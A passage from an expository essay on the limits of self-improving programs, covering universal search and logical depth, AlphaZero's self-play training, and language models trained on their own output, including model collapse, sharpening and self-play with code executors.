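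The constant factors in universal search matter a great deal in practice. A 200-bit solver that needs a million steps runs in a thousandth of a second on a processor that performs a billion steps a second. Universal search needs about 2^200 times as long, which is more than 10^49 years. If the search already contains routines that the solver uses, and the rest of the solver can be described in 40 bits, the factor falls to 2^40. The search then takes about 35 years on one such processor, or 13 days on a thousand. Saving 160 bits of description makes the search 2^160 times faster, or about 10^48 times.

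Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this rule from ordinary programs to language models that reason step by step. They measure the time needed to find a line of reasoning as its length divided by the probability that the model produces it. If training makes a successful line of reasoning 2^Δ times more probable, a search guided by the model finds it 2^Δ times sooner. Each bit of relevant knowledge therefore halves the search time, and a hint that supplies ten useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. Similarly, a mathematician who knows the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can use it in one step instead of finding its proof again.

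They also prove a limit on the speed-up. If past examples and new tasks come independently from the same source, the examples can help only by revealing something about the source, so the logarithm of the speed-up is at most the source's Kolmogorov complexity. Past examples from a very simple source would be of little use. The information that two long passages of human writing share seems to keep growing with their length, which suggests a source with no practical limit of this kind and is a strong argument for outside input.

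Everything a closed program computes follows from its original code and the number of steps, so its earlier results add almost no new information as measured by K. This may look like an argument for the ceiling, but the theorem uses K as a stand-in for a real model's code lengths, and K assumes unlimited time to compute. A real model hasn't yet derived everything it could with unlimited time, and storing a result saves it the time of deriving that result again.

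### Knowledge that a program finds for itself

How much a program can speed up its search with knowledge it has to find first is limited by how long that knowledge takes to find. Achille and Soatto prove that the time needed to reach a solution by way of an intermediate result is at most the product of the times needed for the two stages. Suppose universal search needs 2^50 steps to find a useful shortcut, and then 2^60 steps to solve a task with it. Without storing the shortcut, the search would solve the task in at most about 2^110 steps. Having the shortcut can therefore make the search faster by a factor of at most 2^50, the number of steps needed to find it.

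By this rule, knowledge that saves a factor of 2^160 would take at least 2^160 steps to find in a single search. No computer could run that many steps, so in practice such knowledge would have to come from outside the program.

The search is much faster if the program can find the knowledge in parts and recognize each part when it has it. Suppose the 160 bits consist of eight routines of 20 bits each, and testing a candidate takes about a million steps. Finding one routine means trying about a million candidates, which takes 2^40 steps, or 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. All eight take less than two and a half hours, because the program can test each routine separately and the search times add up instead of multiplying. The eight routines add very little Kolmogorov complexity. Each is the first candidate to pass a test that the program already contained, so a short instruction is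 enough to find it again.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* shows that this can work on a small scale. This version of universal search keeps its solutions to earlier tasks and can use them in later ones. In one experiment it found a way to reuse earlier solutions, and this made the search about a thousand times faster, a saving of about ten bits. Schmidhuber chose the tasks and their order, which is a form of outside help.

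A program without outside input needs its own way to identify which partial results are worth keeping. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call this one of the bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement, and study when a program can predict which tasks or data will lead to further progress. Yampolskiy notes that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, such as being intelligent. He also points out that a change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, so it isn't always clear what counts as an improvement.

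A program can partly avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem by running each candidate for a limited time on a set of problems and comparing the scores. This reliably shows which candidate does better on those problems, but not on any others. Choosing the problems is harder, since a program that improves its score on a poor test may not become better at anything else.

### A budget of steps

The slow growth law also limits what a closed program can achieve, but the limit is in time instead of bits. Suppose p_0 runs for 2^60 steps. The shortest description of this run adds about 72 bits to a program for p_0, so the run adds at most about 72 bits of complexity. The successor's depth at a significance level a little above 92 can exceed p_0's depth at level 20 by at most about 2^60 steps, which is more than a billion billion.

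This budget is large but finite. A data center that performs 10^20 operations a second can add at most about 2^91 steps of depth in a year. By the usual estimate, factoring the 2,048-bit number from the earlier example takes about 2^112 steps, or more than a million years at that rate. Without a better factoring method, a program that spends a year rewriting itself in this data center will not find the factors. Yudkowsky's civilization has a far larger budget, but it is also finite. A complete table of the halting problem for programs of up to 2,100 bits is at least 2^9,999 steps deep, so the civilization can't have one unless its simulation runs for about that many steps.

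Depth is also a more plausible requirement for ability than complexity. Juedes and colleagues proved that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep, and Doty and Moser proved a similar result for polynomial-time depth and problems solvable in exponential time. These theorems are about infinite sequences, so they don't give an exact limit for a program of ten million bits. But they suggest that a program that quickly solves many hard problems must contain the results of a long computation, whether it performed that computation itself or received the results from elsewhere.

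The converse fails, because a program can gain depth without getting better at anything. It could spend a year scrambling a copy of its own code and then store the result. If the scrambling has no shortcut, the stored string is about a year deep. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, objects on similar grounds to using depth as a measure of value. He argues that depth measures how much work it took to make something, and that calling a thing valuable because it took a lot of work repeats the mistake in Marx's labor theory of value. The last California condor would be much harder to replace than one cow among a billion, but the cow is more useful to someone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo still thinks deep objects tend to be valuable, because a part that evolution or a designer produced for one purpose often turns out to be useful for another.

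In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett distinguishes "ambitious" objects from "wise" ones. An ambitious object makes a computer run a long computation that eventually halts. It may itself be shallow, since it contains no evidence that anyone has run the computation. A wise object is deep and makes many other interesting deep objects quick to compute. A self-rewriting program can start out merely ambitious, and the slow growth law allows it to become wise if it runs for long enough. But it has to use those steps to produce results that help with other problems, which requires a good test. Board games provide one because their rules determine who has won.

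## AlphaZero: strong play from the rules alone

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published two programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and the more general AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and became stronger than any human player without studying human games. They are among the closest real examples of the program in the information ceiling, which gets no outside input.

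### The training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a number v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With random weights, neither output is useful.

The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that this search follows. At each position in the tree, it takes the move with the highest value of

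Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries probable moves early, but a move's bonus U shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps returning to the move only if the estimates for the positions it leads to are good. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero repeated this 1,600 times for each move in training, and AlphaZero 800 times.

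Suppose the network assigns 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet move. The search finds that the capture loses a knight three moves later, so it runs 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the quiet move. The network's training target for the quiet move is then 75%.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

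(z − v)² − (the sum of π × log p over all moves),

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here p is the network's probability for a move and π is the share of simulations that the search spent on it. The squared term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, and the sum penalizes departures from the search's choices. The improved network guides the next searches, which can look further because they start from better guesses. Some random noise in the choice of moves keeps the games from all being the same.

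AlphaGo Zero used its best network so far to generate self-play games, and replaced it with a new network only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and trained a single network continuously.

### The runs of 2017

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play the games and 64 second-generation chips to train each network. The table also includes the two AlphaGo Zero runs.

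| Run | Games of self-play | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

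DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It played better than the self-taught network at first and was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. Strong play therefore did not require human games.

### Where the information in the weights comes from

AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024). At 32 bits each, they take up about 883 million bits. Suppose that the rules and the training code take a million bits. Adding a 256-bit seed for a pseudorandom generator and the number of training steps gives a program that prints the trained weights exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is then at most slightly above a million bits, however long the training took.

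This calculation assumes that every step is repeatable. In a run on thousands of chips, small differences in timing can affect which games the network trains on next, and a program that reproduced the weights exactly would have to include a record of those differences. Using real coin tosses instead of a seed would also add bits. Except by luck, these extra bits carry no information about chess.

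The untrained network also fills 110 megabytes, so file size doesn't explain the difference in play. An even shorter program can produce it, using only the seed and a rule for generating random weights. Complexity doesn't explain the difference either, because a program simpler than AlphaZero could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no physical computer could finish the calculation.

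Changing a few characters in the training code can have an enormous effect on what the code produces. Replacing "1" with "10**20" as the number of games adds only five characters, or 40 bits, but at AlphaZero's speed in chess the longer run would take about 2.3 billion years. Most of that run would probably be wasted, because a network of fixed size stops improving at some point, but a tiny fraction of the games is enough to turn a random player into a champion. Someone who wants to play today needs the trained weights, not just the code that could produce them.

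Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero as one reason for introducing epiplexity, because by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures the program seems to have learned almost nothing from its games.

### Strength with and without search

If training stores the results of searches in the weights, the network should play well without searching. Silver and colleagues tested this with AlphaGo Zero after its 40-day training run. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about 75% of games.

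The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with a search distributed over 176 graphics processors. With a single evaluation per move, the trained network thus played almost as well as the older program did with a large search. But if the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program, which means the weights lack much of what a search can find.

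In its chess match with Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's success to the network, which directs the search towards the most promising moves.

Ruoss and colleagues later made the comparison without search for chess. They also included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method.

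| Elo rating | Move probabilities only | Result estimates only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These ratings come from a tournament among programs, so they can't be compared with the Go ratings or with human players' ratings. To play from result estimates, a program has to evaluate the position after every legal move, which takes about 30 evaluations and amounts to looking one move ahead. Playing this way, Leela comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full 400 simulations. A newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

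Ruoss and colleagues also stored search results in a network, without self-play. They had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion moves from human games, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days, and trained a network of 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching. Fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it cannot have memorized the answers. In the same tournament it reached a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish with the time limit used to produce the data. The network didn't learn from the rules alone, because the experiment depended on human games and an existing chess program. But the experiment shows directly that a network can store a large part of a long computation in a form that works for new positions.

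Nobody has fully explained how so much search fits into so few steps. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he had always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network could do this.

### How much search a longer training run replaces

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how computing time in training trades off against computing time in play. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because its difficulty is easy to change. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then had them play on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

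A network with ten times as much training needed about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well. If one network needed a tree of 450 positions to reach a certain strength, a network with ten times the training needed about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needed 2. The trade-off ends at a tree of one position, which involves no search.

The rate relates proportional changes in training and search, but the absolute amounts of computation are very different. Suppose that training takes 10^15 operations and the search for each move takes 1.5 × 10^9. Ten times as much training takes another 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 1.4 × 10^9 on every move, so it reduces the total only after about 6.4 million moves. Jones explains the difference by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that may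 arise. For a single game, extra search takes less computation than extra training, which saves computation only if the program uses the network many times.

Later measurements suggest that the value of additional training depends on the game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, applied the same method to Connect Four and Pentago, two games about placing pieces in a line. By their formula, a player with ten times its opponent's training should score about 78%, whereas Jones's data for Hex imply about 95%. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the games or the design of the networks caused the difference. In both games, strength rose steadily with training until it approached perfect play.

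Estimates are similar for language models, which can spend more computing time on a question by writing out longer reasoning. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, a model with a tenth of the training needed about 1.6 million tokens of reasoning instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times as much computing time per question is often worth about 3 to 10 times as much training. The agreement with Hex may be partly a coincidence, since a chain of reasoning is a very different kind of search.

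### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's weights are useful for playing chess, unlike a year's worth of scrambled code, and some of what they contain is also useful to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of numbers v. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total size that gave a higher score to every position in the preferred line than to the corresponding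 position in a rejected one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.)

Most of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the network's activity on human games could account for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

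Teaching a concept to the earlier version took far less computation than discovering it had. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the earlier version did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-phase test. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

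| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

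*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a similar one afterwards.

The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do that anyway. They call the result a proof of concept. It is modest but direct evidence that a program can, by computation alone, find ideas that are new and useful to experts.

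### Why nobody can prove the weights deep

Training probably made the weights logically deep, because nobody knows a fast way to calculate them from the rules. By the slow growth law, training can hardly have added more depth than the number of steps it took. *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), a summary of Jang's interview, puts AlphaGo Zero's training at about 3 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 2^78.

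This is only an upper limit on the weights' depth. To prove that they are this deep, someone would have to show that no faster program of about the same length as the training code produces them. If the code is a million bits long, there are about 2^1,000,000 programs to check, and no shorter proof is known.

Even a successful proof would apply only to one particular list of numbers. Another program might play equally well and take much less time to produce. The open-source program KataGo is some evidence of this. According to the same summary, it learned strong Go from the rules with a fortieth of the computation that AlphaGo Zero used. Later improvements and cheaper hardware have reduced the cost of a final training run to about $3,000. *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that AlphaZero's chess engine originally cost tens of millions of dollars.

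Jones found that the training needed to play Hex perfectly rose about sevenfold with each increase in the width of the board. But this figure is for one method, and a better one could need less training. The experiments show that the known methods gain strength by computing for a long time and storing the results, but they don't show that every method must do so.

### What the rules supply

AlphaZero had the rules of the game in its code, which gave it two advantages that most programs lack. Its search could compute exactly which position would follow from any move, and it could determine without error who had won. Self-play could not have revealed a mistake in the coded rules, since the same rules decided every game.

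In chess and Go, too, everything that matters for good play follows from the rules, so a program can in principle work it out. During its training, AlphaZero found and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human openings. It could not have learned their names, or which one a particular opponent prefers, because those facts do not follow from the rules.

AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. The same method worked for three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. For each game, DeepMind had to supply new rules and restart training from random weights. Outside board games, exact rules and a reliable way to judge results are often missing. A computer can check whether a position is checkmate in a fraction of a second, but no known program can work out from first principles whether a new drug is safe.

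## Language models trained on their own output

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Developers increasingly train models on generated text, because good human text is limited and a model can generate as much text as they can pay for. In the simplest loop, a model answers a set of questions, a filter discards the answers that look bad, and the model trains on the rest before it answers again.

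Training a language model on its own output resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but usually without the exact rules of a game. Some versions of this training ruin the model, and others improve it, at least for a while.

### What can enter the loop

Let X stand for the facts about the world that matter for a task, Z_t for the model's weights after t rounds, and D_t for the text that the model generates and keeps in that round. If the model also does the filtering, D_t depends only on Z_t and some random numbers, and the next weights depend only on D_t and more random numbers. The data processing inequality then gives

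I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t).

In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) call such a loop information-closed. For example, a model whose training text ends in June can write a thousand reports of a football match played in July, each with a different score, but its weights contain no information that the filter could use to identify the correct score.

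If an outside signal S also influences the training, the limit becomes

I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t).

The last term is the information about X that the signal carries and the model lacks. S could be a person who saw the match and answers yes or no to a proposed score. Each answer carries at most one bit on average, and much less if correct guesses are rare. Testing one guess at a random 20-bit password yields about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

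Li and colleagues also count proof checkers and software tests as outside signals, but these fit the formula less well. The rules of a proof language determine whether a proof is valid. A model given those rules and unlimited time could work out every verdict itself, so the last term would be zero. A proof checker can still help a model with limited time, but Shannon's measure cannot account for this help.

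### A proof of decline and its assumptions

Zenil (2026) uses the same inequality in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* to argue that closed loops lead to decline. In Zenil's setup, each new language model imitates a mixture of texts, with a share α from the outside world and the rest from the previous model. If α were zero and the imitation perfect, every model would be an exact copy of the one before. Real training uses finite samples, which cause two kinds of error.

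Language models trained on their own output can lose rare expressions. An expression that makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent, a successor that copies the sample's frequencies will never use it, and neither will any later model trained the same way. With samples of this size, the chance that two outputs differ falls on average by one part in a thousand each round, so it halves in about 700 rounds.

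A model trained on its own output can also drift. If each round shifts the model's average by a random error, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance of their total is 100 times that of a single round. If 10% of the training data in every round comes from outside the model, that data pulls the average back each time and keeps the variance below about 5.3 times that of a single round.

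Zenil concluded that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". The conclusion depends on the assumptions that each model imitates its predecessor's output without selecting the better parts, that the share of outside data shrinks to zero while each round's error stays about as large as before, and that there is no exact checker. Zenil grants that AlphaZero's results can be checked perfectly against the rules of the game, but argues that open-ended language has nothing comparable. The argument also uses Shannon's measure of information, which ignores computing time.

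A revised version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, takes up this last point and accepts that computation can help even when no information enters. In one experiment, Zenil used a list of 11,250 simple rules that generate sequences of 0s and 1s. For each of 48 target rules, several predictors were given the first 16 bits of the sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging the predictions of all listed rules that matched the 16 bits gave 74.8%, but only when the program could search descriptions of up to 26 bits. The extra search improved the predictions without any new observations, though Zenil had also given the program a large hint by supplying a list that contained the right rule.

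In a second experiment, programs started with eight bits of the sequence and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. Accuracy stayed at 53.8% when each program used its own best rule to generate the new bits. It reached 99.0% when the new bits came from random positions in the true sequence, and 100% when the program selected the positions.

Almost all of this gain came from outside data, since the "verifier" in the experiment revealed true bits. Computation reduced the amount of data needed by choosing which positions to reveal, which cut the average number of rounds to find the rule from 7.25 to 5.04. At one bit per round, plus the eight starting bits, that is about 13 bits, close to the 13.5 needed to pick one rule out of 11,250.

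### Replacing real data or keeping it

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors showed that models trained on earlier models' output gradually become less accurate representations of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes their experiments with three kinds of model, including the language model OPT. Errors accumulated in early rounds of training, and rare events disappeared permanently in later ones.

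*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that a model collapses if each round's text replaces all the earlier data. Adding each round's text to the earlier data, including the original human text, prevents collapse instead of merely delaying it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose we estimate an average from n real measurements, and call the variance of the estimate's error v. We then generate n artificial measurements around that estimate and make a new estimate. If the artificial data replace the real data, the new estimate has the old error plus a fresh one of the same size, for a total variance of 2v. After 100 rounds it is 100v. If we pool all the data instead, the second round's fresh error affects only half of the data and adds v/4. The third round adds v/9, and so on. The total stays below

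v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64v,

however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this number and studies how widely the result holds.

After 100 rounds of pooling, only 1% of the data is real, and the share keeps falling towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes the same observation about accumulating data in general. This is a problem for Zenil's first version, which treats accumulation as a case where the share of outside data stays above some minimum. In the calculation, the error stays bounded even though that share vanishes, because the pool grows and each new error has less effect.

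*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) defines collapse differently, which is why its result seems to contradict this one. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the generated share vanishes, where collapse means that the mixed dataset does worse than an equally large one made up entirely of real data. An error of 1.64v is a collapse under this definition, because 100 times as many real measurements would have reduced the error to v/100. It isn't a collapse if the term means that the error keeps growing, and a developer who has no more real data to collect will care mostly about that definition.

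Accumulation preserves the information that the outside data supplied, but it doesn't improve the model. Improvement requires generated text that contains something the model could not already use.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors V, such as all programs that run within a time limit or all networks of a certain type. Let H_V(Y) be the average number of bits needed to encode Y with the best predictor in V, and H_V(Y|X) the same when the predictor also sees X. The predictive V-information from X to Y is

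I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. Unlike epiplexity, V-information doesn't count the length of the predictor.

Suppose a general sends a one-bit order, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", with equal probability. A coin toss supplies a key bit. The encrypted message is 0 if the order and the key agree and 1 if they differ. An enemy intercepts both the encrypted message and the key, but can only use predictors that read one of the two bits.

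Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the order was. The best allowed predictor therefore still needs one bit to encode the order, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0. If somebody compares the two bits and gives the enemy the decrypted order, the same predictors can read it directly, and the V-information rises to one bit. Shannon's mutual information is one bit both before and after, because it is defined for an enemy who can use any predictor, including one that compares the bits.

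Xu and colleagues give a more realistic example, a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. For programs that analyse ordinary language, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about the subject of the text, and decrypting it creates usable information. In this sense, processing can violate the data processing inequality.

The part of the inequality that concerns unknown facts still holds under this definition. If X is independent of Y, then I_V(X → Y) is zero for every class V. Processing X cannot change this, so no amount of computation helps with the July match.

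For a language model, V could be the answers the model can give immediately. Extra computation, such as long reasoning or a comparison of many attempts, takes the place of decryption. If the model trains on the results, it may later be able to give them without the extra computation.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study a form of self-training that works this way, which they call sharpening. They accept that a model cannot create information it doesn't have, and attribute the gain to computation. A model can quickly calculate the probability it assigns to any given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

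Suppose a model can start its answer in one of two ways. It gives the first opening a probability of 60%, divided evenly among ten different answers, so each has 6%. It gives the second opening 40%, and nine times out of ten this leads to the same answer, which has 36%. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, it takes the first opening and ends up with a 6% answer. If it instead samples ten answers and keeps the one with the highest total probability, it finds the 36% answer about 99% of the time.

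The model then trains on the answers it kept. Once the best answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most probable token at each step always produces it, so one attempt replaces ten.

The method works only if the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability tend to be correct. One version of sharpening in effect raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, cubing and rescaling gives 78%, 17% and 5%. If the second answer is the correct one, the model's chance of answering correctly falls from 30% to 17%.

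The model must also produce its best answer often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives its best answer. If p is one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand attempts. A version that explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but only for models with suitable mathematical structure.

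Finally, the trained model must be able to store the result. Many answers can be sampled in parallel, and after training a single attempt can replace them. Step-by-step reasoning is serial, however, and Huang and colleagues cite research showing that training cannot in general compress it into one step.

In one test of sharpening, researchers trained models on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. The baseline was the original model choosing its most probable token at each step. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12% on logic puzzles and by 2% on elementary school arithmetic. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of nearly 6 points. These gains are proportional, so a 19% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%.

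No checker selected the training answers, so the gain came from computation and from what the models had learned in their original training. The figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, however, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising in earlier tests and reported the best version of the model from each training run. Identifying that version presumably required the correct answers, which would have supplied a small amount of outside information.

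Without training, the benefit of generating more answers usually levelled off at around 10 or 20. In some cases more answers made the result worse, either because the model was too weak to judge them or because short answers without any reasoning had the highest probability. Further rounds of sharpening have no effect once the trained model reliably gives the answer that was most probable under the original model.

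### Models that mark their own answers

Some methods let the model write new questions as well. In R-Zero, one copy of a model proposes questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the questioner's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The reward is highest when half the answers agree and falls to 0.2 when nine out of ten do. This favours questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, but also questions where the majority answer is doubtful.

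Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH peaked in round 4, levelled off, and declined from round 9. The early improvement came from computation, because a vote among several answers is more reliable than a single answer. Later rounds mostly trained the model on things it could already write.

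To detect this, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. The difference fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They use this difference to decide when to stop and to give unfamiliar examples more weight. It is a flawed measure of learning because meaningless random text is also hard to predict and would count as new.

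The choice of training examples can also narrow the range of problems a model trains on. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) examined models that work with images and text. The original training data was balanced across five difficulty levels. In the data the models generated for themselves, the easiest level made up 51.1%, and the hardest had nearly disappeared.

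A model's standards can also drift. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer from a conversation what the user needed, then decide whether a reply met that need. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own verdicts while keeping the replies the same. It accepted fewer replies after each round of training and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its individual criticisms looked reasonable.

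*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a limit on how accurately any program can use its own evidence to decide whether a change has made it worse. Let TV be the largest difference between an observation's probability after a good change and its probability after a bad one. The rate of rejecting good changes plus the rate of accepting bad ones is at least 1 − TV. If no observation's probability differs by more than 10 percentage points, the two rates add up to at least 90%, so at least one of them is 45% or higher. An outside check helps only if it makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart.

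### Self-play with a code executor or a proof checker

*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the majority vote with a code executor. A language model proposes a short program and an input, and the executor runs them to get the output. The executor rejects code that is invalid, unsafe or gives different results on different runs. The model then practises three kinds of task: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that makes the program produce a given output, and writing a program that fits several input-output examples.

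The second kind lets a model generate problems for itself that it can't yet solve, because some programs are much easier to run than to invert. The executor can reliably check any proposed input by running the program on it, even if the model has no method for solving the problem.

The "zero" in the name refers to the practice problems. The method starts with a language model that has already learned programming from human writing and code. The executor adds correct results, which follow from the rules of the programming language. Self-play can therefore improve a model's skill with programs without teaching it any facts about the world. How much it achieves for its training cost is less clear. *CoSPlay* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes the gains as limited and the training costs as prohibitive.

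*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) examines how much of the improvement in such systems depends on the checker. It compares two rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. One reward only sharpened the model's existing preferences, while the other depended on whether the model succeeded at the task. In tests of three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on mathematics, sharpening gave limited gains and could become unstable, while task rewards gave larger and more stable gains. Both versions used additional computation, so the difference came from checking the answers.

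If a reward is based on an answer key and the answer follows from the question, as in mathematics, the key saves the model the work of finding or confirming the answer. If the answer is a historical date the model has never seen, the key also supplies outside information.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data worked much better for training than unchecked generated data and, in some settings, better than the full set of human-written examples.

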